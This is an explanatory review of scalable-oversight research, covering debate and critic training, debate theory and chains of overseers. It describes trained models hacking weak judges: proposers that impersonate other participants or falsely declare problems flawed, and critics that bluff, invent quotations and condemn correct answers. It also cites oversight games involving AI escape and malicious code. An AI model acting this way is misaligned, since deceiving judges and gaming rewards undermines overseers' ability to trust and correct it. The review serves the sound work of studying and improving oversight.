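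### Automation bias and the design of help

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over one's own correct judgement. Psychologists were already studying it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. When a system is usually right, accepting its advice without checking often saves time and does little harm. An explanation can make the bias worse because it gives the person a reason to agree, and a wrong answer with a fluent explanation may look better supported than a right answer without one.

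Simple precautions have had limited success. The Google DeepMind researchers warned raters in several places that the AI could be wrong, but some displays still led raters to rely on it too much. Shi and colleagues hid the AI's confidence and shuffled its suggestions, yet people repeated many of its mistakes. Dividing a task into steps did not always make people think for themselves either. On cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

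Having the AI show evidence without a conclusion has the best support so far, at least for raters with little practice. The rater draws the conclusion and can use a quotation even if the AI has misread it. This approach suits tasks where the relevant evidence is short and easy to check. For a long proof or a complex program, finding the relevant part may depend on the AI's interpretation.

Opposing arguments can also reduce over-reliance, but people have to engage with them. In the COVID-19 experiment, people could question the debaters over three rounds and gave up fewer correct verdicts than they did with a consultant. The fact-checkers who saw two long written analyses gained nothing, but they may have skipped them.

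Another option is to ask for the person's verdict before showing any help. Both Shi and colleagues and *Human-AI Complementarity* cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since the COVID-19 judges also gave a first verdict and a consultant still persuaded many of them to abandon correct ones. But a developer who records both verdicts keeps the independent judgement even if the person later changes it. On items with known answers, the developer can also compare the two verdicts to measure how often help corrects or misleads people.

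## What happens when models are trained with a critic

Experiments on labels measure how well a judge handles the answers and criticisms that models write before any training, but training changes both. The proposer shifts towards answers that the judge accepts despite the critic's objections, while a critic rewarded for every rejection shifts towards objections that persuade the judge, whether or not they are true. A critic that improves the labels at the start may therefore be useless or harmful a few hundred steps later. It is also possible for a critic that doesn't help at first to become useful, because it has more to correct once the proposer has begun to exploit the judge.

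The judge in the earlier example approves 80% of correct answers and 90% of persuasive wrong ones, so plain training eventually favours the wrong ones. A critic that exposes the flaw in each wrong answer and quibbles with each correct one might lower approval to 60% for correct answers and 30% for wrong ones. The judge would then reject twice as many correct answers as before, but training would favour correct answers. If the critic instead found a complaint that worked equally well against every answer, approval might fall to 5% for both kinds, and the reward would carry no information about correctness.

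### Google DeepMind's training runs

The fullest test so far is the August 2026 study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The same model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at first, but that model soon overtook it.

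The proposer's reward r was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer, and the critic received 1 − r. Both could reason privately before writing the text the judge would see. To train the two roles together, the researchers picked one turn of each debate at random, generated several versions of it and continued the debate from each one to a verdict, so about half of the training went into the proposer's answers and half into the critic's comments. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results, except in one comparison run where the key supplied the reward.

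| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with critic (debate) | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate scored 2.11 points higher than RLAIF, which is 45% of the 4.67-point gain from using the answer key. This percentage is uncertain because the answer-key score, which sets the ceiling, comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, debate's gain would be 66% of the gap between RLAIF and the ceiling.

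Kenton, Janzer and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than RLAIF's, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the answer key to find each run's peak. This may have favoured debate slightly, because a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances of a lucky measurement.

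### Staying at the peak

In the RLAIF runs, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient.

This stability matters more to a developer than the two-point difference between the peaks. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, which in RLAIF doesn't show that the peak has passed, so they could reach 72.6% only by happening to stop at the right moment. With debate, they could stop almost anywhere on the plateau and get close to 74.7%.

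Accuracy could stay steady even if the proposer and critic kept changing in ways that cancelled each other out. To check for this, the researchers matched saved versions of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies.

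The transcripts give some idea of what the critic prevented. Without one, the proposer learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed, and add passages written as if by another participant in the exchange. About 90% of answers contained such passages 30% of the way through training. The judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not become common.

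Tricks of this kind seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical ability does. A policy trained with rewards from the answer key scored much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the rewards came from the judge, even with only a fifth of the training problems. The researchers' explanation is that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while a mathematical skill may apply to only a few. If so, a small number of exploitable problems could teach a policy habits that affect all its work.

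The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers on purpose. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, presumably because the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. Debate again held up better than RLAIF. Overriding an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, though, since a model that had already learned to deceive might be much harder to correct.

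### When the critic fools the judge

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs that didn't limit the critic's visible text, its comments became much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently treated length as a sign of a strong case. In a post about the study, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight Team add that the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the answer before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

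A critic that wins too often leaves the proposer little to learn from. Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. All eight votes would go against about 66% of the correct answers and 92% of the wrong ones, so most answers of both kinds would earn zero. The remaining signal favors correct answers but is weak, and it disappears if the critic is equally good at persuading the judge to reject correct and wrong answers.

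The researchers solved this by penalising criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words in separate runs. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking by the critic unless developers restrict the players. The drawback of a limit is that a hundred words may be enough to identify a wrong line but not to explain a subtle error.

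Even with the limits, the critic became less honest during training. At first it often conceded that a solution was right, but by late training it rarely did, whether it was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against them. The trained critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and quibbled about the wording of problems, which seldom did. This limits how far the label experiments by Elasky and colleagues carry over to training, because their critics were free to agree with the proposer, while a reward of 1 − r gives a critic nothing for agreeing with an answer that the judge accepts.

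In the same post, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend a one-sided critic by comparing it to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. They discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so a lie by the critic does no harm if it leads to better answers. This is reasonable as long as real flaws remain easier to attack than imaginary ones. They are less comfortable with the emphatic, superficial appeals they found in the transcripts, which suggest that the critic was hacking the judge. Because the proposer and critic share weights, the habit of bluffing might also carry over into the model's other work. The experiment did not test this.

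An answer key makes it possible to reward the critic for the truth, and the researchers tried this with a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or its first assessment may have been too hard to change. In either case, a critic may correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, which may help explain why debate's accuracy levelled off below that of the answer-key run.

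Another way to discourage invented faults is to verify the criticism. In one proposed method, the critic has to name a test that the output will fail, and an outside checker runs the test before any reward is given. This works for a program that crashes on a particular input, but not for an objection that no checker can settle.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

In a smaller 2026 experiment, the critic hacked the judge but the proposer improved anyway. The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B as a weak judge, on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried debates with a single critique and longer ones with a rebuttal and a closing speech by the critic. In their baseline, which they called consultancy, the proposer's solution went straight to the judge, as in RLAIF.

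With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced proposers that were more accurate than the baseline but less accurate than those trained with an answer key. When the judge was the same Qwen model, the methods did not clearly differ. That judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add very little.

After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's own verdicts got much worse in the longer debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

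Accuracy still rose partly because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each according to how far its score was above or below their average. Suppose harsh criticism lowers the scores of correct attempts from 0.9 to 0.3 and of wrong attempts from 0.7 to 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still score 0.2 higher than the wrong ones, so the proposer gets the same training signal.

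This result warrants caution because it comes from one random seed per set-up, and the researchers had put more effort into improving the prompts for debate than for the baseline. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered this kind of problem before training. They think the researchers therefore handicapped it by limiting each piece of text, including private reasoning, to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

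### Variants that failed, and what debate costs

Simpler changes to RLAIF did not match debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked it to choose the better one, hoping that a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the judge that saw a single solution, because the choice often depended on something other than correctness. Plain RLHF also usually collects preferences through pairwise comparison, so this result is a warning for developers who expect a second answer to substitute for a critic. Asking the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined more steeply.

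In early trials, allowing draws in debate and using a critic that did not train alongside the proposer also failed, each giving results similar to RLAIF or worse. The researchers conclude that the proposer and critic have to train together, but they give few details of these trials.

Training with a critic is slower than RLAIF. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch improved the proposer's answers. Sharing one model between the roles may let them interfere with each other, while using two models would double the memory needed. Spending the same money on longer RLAIF training would not help, since its accuracy was already falling. Spending it on a more capable judge might, but the study did not make that comparison.

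Using maths problems may have both helped and hurt debate. A clear right answer gives the critic something definite to argue about, and a judge may find it much harder to tell sound criticism from persuasive criticism in an essay or a research plan. But the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. If the critic found a real error in one step, the judge still had to work out whether the proposer had reached the right number anyway, which made pointing out the error less useful. The Google DeepMind team plans to study debate on tasks without answer keys, and suggests that a stronger model's verdicts could be used in place of known correct answers.

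### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined what training adds to a critic without training one. In 2026, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques attacking each solution. In some tests, Sonnet also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem then required more than 50,000 pieces of text and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each exchange on how likely the solution was to be right.

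The researchers then used best-of-n sampling to imitate stronger optimisation. If a solution has the k-th lowest score among N, the probability that best-of-n selects it is:

P = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no sampled solution scores higher, and the second subtracts the chance that they all score lower. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-scoring one has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% under random choice. Reversing the ranking in the same formula makes the critic favour the critiques that lower the judge's score most. A solution's value is its average score against those critiques, and the proposer favours the solutions with the highest values. The researchers could therefore strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

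Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on grid puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, where the proposer was exploiting the judge. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the decline on programming and reduced this exploitation on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on average. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate, instead of debating, did not account for the gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

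One programming problem shows that a stronger critique can help but may still be unreliable. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a network with several arms. For two arms of length 1, the proposer's formula gave 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, found no contradiction, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero. The judge was right to reject the program, but the critique's answer was also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the end of an arm, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the other end.

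In a follow-up, Arcadia Alignment found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging the judge's scores for a solution over several critiques reduced noise. Searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer with a fixed critic might therefore gain more from using several ordinary critiques per answer than from searching for the most damaging one.

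The main results cover only 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic. The debaters could not reason privately, so their critiques often listed several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. The judge replied with a single word, but letting it reason changed little on the programming problems, where this was tried.

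### What the opponent contributes

An opponent could help by revealing information the judge needs, or simply by making the judge harder to exploit. Researchers tried to separate these effects in August 2026 with an updated version of an image game from the original debate proposal. An agent sees a whole image and names what it shows, while the judge sees only four of the image's 36 cells. In consultancy, the agent chooses all four cells. In debate, an adversary chooses two of them to make the agent's claim look wrong.

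In this game, a search program calculated the agents' best moves, and the agents did not learn. The researchers weakened the agents by quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the best fraction of the options. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so a consultant limited to the best 1% would pick at random from about 589. Quantilisation also limits risk, because an agent that picks from the top fraction q can make any option at most 1/q times as likely as random choice would. A rare trick therefore stays fairly rare unless q is small.

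When the judge had learned only from random cells, the consultant's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points between its weakest and strongest settings on the six image sets. Debate's accuracy changed much less, and at the strongest setting it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than the consultant's. But the consultant that revealed cells at random came within 2.9 points of debate's best accuracy, so restraining the agent was almost as effective as giving it an opponent.

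Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that the agents chose. On handwritten digits, with a judge that could also see the agent's claim, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The researchers conclude that the adversary had mainly kept the agent away from the unusual combinations of cells that fooled the untrained judge. This may be specific to this game, since four random cells often contain useful evidence about an image, while four random lines of a long report probably would not. Training the judge also required the correct labels, which a developer who needs debate would not have.

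The earliest successful training experiment also suggests that opponents help without refuting much. Anthropic (2023) had tried to train debaters and a judge together, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts. The debaters never saw which answer was right during this training. As they got better at winning, the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

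To find out where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues added its ingredients one at a time:

| What the judge used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Separate scores for a consultant on each side, averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Most of the nine-point difference came from the judge hearing both sides, and at most two points came from the replies. The judge was just as accurate when the debaters had no chance to reply as in longer debates. With training, the debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did (a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.51), which suggests the consultants had learned the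 peculiarities of one judge. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Why the studies disagree

The training experiments used different models, tasks and rules, and several of their conflicts probably come from those choices.

| Experiment | Limit on the critic | Judge | Effect of the critic on answers |
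|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, main runs | 50–150 words | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Higher peak, no collapse |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, early runs | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Collapse |
| Qwen model on MATH | 768 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Better than without a critic |
| Arcadia Alignment, best-of-n | One to three paragraphs | Qwen3.6-35B | Better on programming |

A critic that hacked the judge ruined the proposer in Google DeepMind's early runs but not in the Qwen experiment. One possible reason is that the Qwen critic could write only a few hundred words and never gained complete control of the judge. Training length may also matter, because a judge that still slightly favours correct answers after a short run could stop doing so in a longer one. If so, the accuracy gains in the Qwen experiment might not have lasted.

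The disagreement over whether to train the critic also has a plausible explanation. Best-of-n starts afresh on each problem, so neither side can discover a trick on one problem and use it on the next. In reinforcement learning, the proposer has thousands of attempts to find out what a fixed critic overlooks, but a critic trained alongside it can adapt. If this explanation is right, a fixed critic is enough when optimisation is light but falls behind in a long training run. That would also explain why Google DeepMind's fixed critic failed, although that critic may have been a poor match for the task.

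*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a much more negative result with a different protocol. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true, and the prover then picks the one where the estimator seems most mistaken. In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding an error in a part that nobody can check. But the trained models learned strategies that exploited the estimator or produced uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou attribute this to the gap between the strategies that are best in theory and those that training can find, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. However, both of their models started from Llama 3.2 1B, which may be too small to divide an argument about a long story into useful parts. The failure is also weak evidence about a single short critique from a much stronger model.

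The findings also conflict on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not further improve the labels in the pairs where criticism helped, but they did not conclude that rebuttals have no value in training. Google DeepMind's runs support that caution. With the standard judge, letting the proposer rebut the critic did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critic that bluffed and invented quotations misled this judge, whose verdicts stayed accurate longest when the proposer could respond. With the rebuttal, the policy became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a single critique. The rebuttals were often loud and accusatory, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had heard from both sides.

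## Whether more layers of assistance bridge a larger gap

In Google DeepMind's runs, an extra round of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge more than it helped the standard judge. If weaker judges benefit from longer debates, developers might be able to keep overseeing more capable models by adding layers of help. The theory of debate supports this hope, but only under assumptions that real models and judges may not meet. Developers could also build a chain of overseers, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, but each added step is another point where oversight could fail.

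### How a long debate extends the judge's reach

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) analyzed what a judge can settle in terms of the classes that computer scientists use to rank problems by difficulty. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, more turns let this judge settle harder questions.

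| What the judge sees | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | P | Does this setting satisfy all the rules of a 3-SAT puzzle? |
| One argument that it can check | NP | Does any setting satisfy all the rules? |
| An argument and one reply | Σ₂P | Is there a move that works against every possible reply? |
| A debate that can grow with the question | PSPACE | Who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves? |

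PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues compare ordinary reinforcement learning to NP, because the model finds an output and the judge only has to check it. Plain RLHF therefore corresponds to NP in this analogy, and debate could extend oversight to PSPACE.

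One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a whole range. The proposer claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). On each turn, the proposer has to split its count between the two halves of the range, and the critic picks which half to examine next.

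| Turn | Proposer's counts | True counts | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7: 4, 8–15: 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–11: 1, 12–15: 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–13: 1, 14–15: 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14: 0, 15: 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks on every turn that the counts add up and then tests 15, which is 3 × 5, so the proposer loses. If the proposer had said six, it could have given true counts throughout, and the critic would have had no false count to pick. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 turns and a billion would take 30, but the judge would still test only one number.

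Longer debates can also matter in everyday questions. In another example from the same paper, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the third statement would have chosen Alaska because of a passport delay that the traveller could avoid.

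The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which a proposer writes out the result of every step in a long calculation and a critic points to one wrong step. If the calculation has about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs 20 bits to learn which step the critic means and three more to check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

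### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies. Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because the critic has to know which half of the range contains the false count. In a range of a billion numbers, the critic could have to count the primes itself. Their case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

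The judge must also be right about the final step. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. An honest proposer gives the correct count of primes from 0 to 127, and a dishonest critic steers the debate to 91 in seven turns. The proposer correctly says that 91 is not prime but loses because the judge disagrees, even if the judge is right about the other 127 numbers. Debaters can seek out a judge's systematic errors just as a policy does in training, and a larger argument gives them more opportunities to find one.

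Such errors may also do disproportionate harm during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn how the judge rules. For any fixed number d above 1, it constructs a problem that the best learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. When a model learns directly from labels, k wrong labels need not add many more than k mistakes in the long run. The result covers specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that debate is usually this fragile.

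Finally, the argument has to break into parts that the judge can check. This is easy for a count, because the total is the sum of the counts for its two halves. It is harder for an expert's opinion based on experience, because the expert may be right without being able to give an argument that a layperson could follow.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions under rules based on the original proposal. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules, for example by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

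They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factors, and split the claim into "none below X" and "none above X". The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number.

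The honest debater could instead prove that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater would then reply that this proof must contain an error somewhere, the same objection the honest debater made. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But in their physics debates, they could not find a feature that separated dishonest arguments from honest ones.

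In their recipe for building such an argument, the debater picks a relevant subclaim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater defends that subclaim in the same way, and so on. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

If nobody knows where the flaw is, the critic can only search at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is fatally wrong. Checking ten random steps finds the error 1% of the time. If the argument failed only when at least 200 steps were wrong, ten checks would find an error in a failed argument at least 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite many errors. They believe many important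 decisions have neither kind of argument behind them.

### Debate rules for limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. The critic points to a wrong step, and the judge examines only that step. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

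The condition is that a complete argument exists and that people could verify it by reading all of it carefully. This suits a long legal contract, which is laborious but possible to read in full. It excludes the main attraction of the original theory, which was that a debate could settle questions whose full argument is too large for anyone to write down.

The protocol also has a version for questions people disagree about. Suppose the proposer, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning, predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in a study. If the critic objects, the developer asks raters, and the proposer wins if the result is close enough to its prediction. The proof requires that errors in such predictions affect the conclusion by at most K times the largest error. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol imply tens of millions of ratings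 for the disputed step. The theorem shows how the number of ratings grows, but it doesn't give developers a practical number to collect. It also doesn't establish what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol that Guan and Hou later tested. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The prover picks a subclaim and must say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

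Suppose a dishonest prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which one is false. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gets little reward. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to one point.

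The paper proves that a suitable estimator, using computing power comparable to the prover's, can on average stop a dishonest prover from profiting. An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability and in the main theorem. The protocol may reject a true answer if the only argument for it depends on every step being right, as many mathematical proofs do. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's computation also rises at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

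### What each layer of debate costs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) calculates the burden that each further layer adds. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must not support it, so a critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could reverse the result, and the chance of finding it falls to one in 50.

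The protocol sets a limit, ρ, on how sensitive an argument may be, and the proposer loses if it exceeds that limit. In the example, ρ is about 4 for 66 papers and 50 for 50 papers. Within the limit, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false claim to another false claim one layer down. After d layers, the chance of catching a dishonest proposer is at least:

(1/ρ)ᵈ

The table shows how many debates a developer would need for a 95% chance of catching the proposer at least once, if each debate had only this minimum chance.

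| Layers | Chance per debate, ρ = 4 | Debates needed | Chance per debate, ρ = 50 | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 2% | 149 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 0.04% | 7,488 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 0.0008% | about 374,000 |

For a robust argument, this still takes much less work than checking everything, since three layers with 99 subclaims each contain 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues' guarantee also holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. They prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. The work of oversight then multiplies with each layer. It grew slowly in the earlier calculation because those debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw.

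### When researchers trained the debaters

These proofs show that good strategies exist, but training may not find them. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that opposed debaters cannot learn but cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

Guan and Hou attribute their negative result to four conditions of prover-estimator debate that did not hold in practice. In their experiment on long passages, a stronger language model judged the final subclaims. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning and the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts.

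| What the theory needs | What happened |
|---|---|
| Well-calibrated probabilities | The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, with no steady improvement |
| Stable arguments | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support |
| A prover that exploits wrong estimates | The prover barely changed from its starting model |
| A reliable judge of the final step | The judge's verdicts were noisy |

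Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not solve the problem. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, but their experiment is too limited to establish that. In the main run, they updated the prover only once every five rounds for up to 100 rounds, or at most about 20 times. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the theory, but the results do show that a developer can't assume the theory's conditions will hold just because the rewards follow the protocol.

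### Chains of overseers

Another way to add layers is to have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Recursive reward modelling has this form. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how often such a chain would succeed by using Elo scores, the rating system from chess. Each model has one score as an overseer and another as the opponent trying to defeat oversight:

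chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

An overseer with the same score as its opponent succeeds half the time. Its chance of success falls to 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

The researchers measured these scores in four games: debate, in which the overseer was a judge who had to pick the right side; the party game Mafia; a search for malicious changes in computer code; and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape. They compared the scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. In debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' scores hardly changed with ability. In the code game, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors.

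The researchers used these trends to estimate the chance of success when the final model is 400 general points above the first overseer and the developer uses the best number of steps. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the role-play. A judge who guesses would be right in 50% of debates, so the debate figure is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. As the gap grows further, success in debate approaches 50% and the other rates generally keep falling.

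These are rough projections. The most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 is outside the range the researchers tested. The debate trend also comes from just 20 questions. It is also uncertain how well general ability predicts oversight, since a larger capability lead did not delay judge hacking in Wang's experiments.

### When an extra step helps

Every step in a chain has to succeed, so small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a five-step chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a ten-step chain about 60%. For a five-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

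An extra step is still worthwhile if it makes the others reliable enough to compensate. In the simplest version of the model, scores in the game rise point for point with general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points it would lead by against an equally capable opponent. Then:

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a) / 400))]ⁿ

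The table applies this formula to a total gap of 800 points.

| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |
| 400 points | 9.1% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| 800 points | 50.0% | 82.6% | 88.3% | 86.8% | 80.9% |

If the task gives the overseer no advantage, even an equally capable overseer fails half the time, so adding steps lowers the chance of success. With an advantage of 400 points, using four steps more than triples the chance of success, but only to one in three. Making the steps smaller eventually stops helping, because even with this advantage the overseer would fail 9% of the time against an equally capable opponent. A developer who wants to use a long chain therefore needs a task that strongly favours the overseer.

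The measured games fit this pattern. In debate, Mafia and the role-play, where the overseer gained more from general ability than its opponent did, the best number of steps rose with the gap. In the code game, two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger ones.

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of real overseers. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time if they all fail on the same occasions, 75% if no two ever fail together, and about 77% if they are independent. The chain could succeed even less often if a model that passes its check carries smaller faults into its work as the next overseer, because the later steps would then be less reliable than they were when the developer tested them separately.
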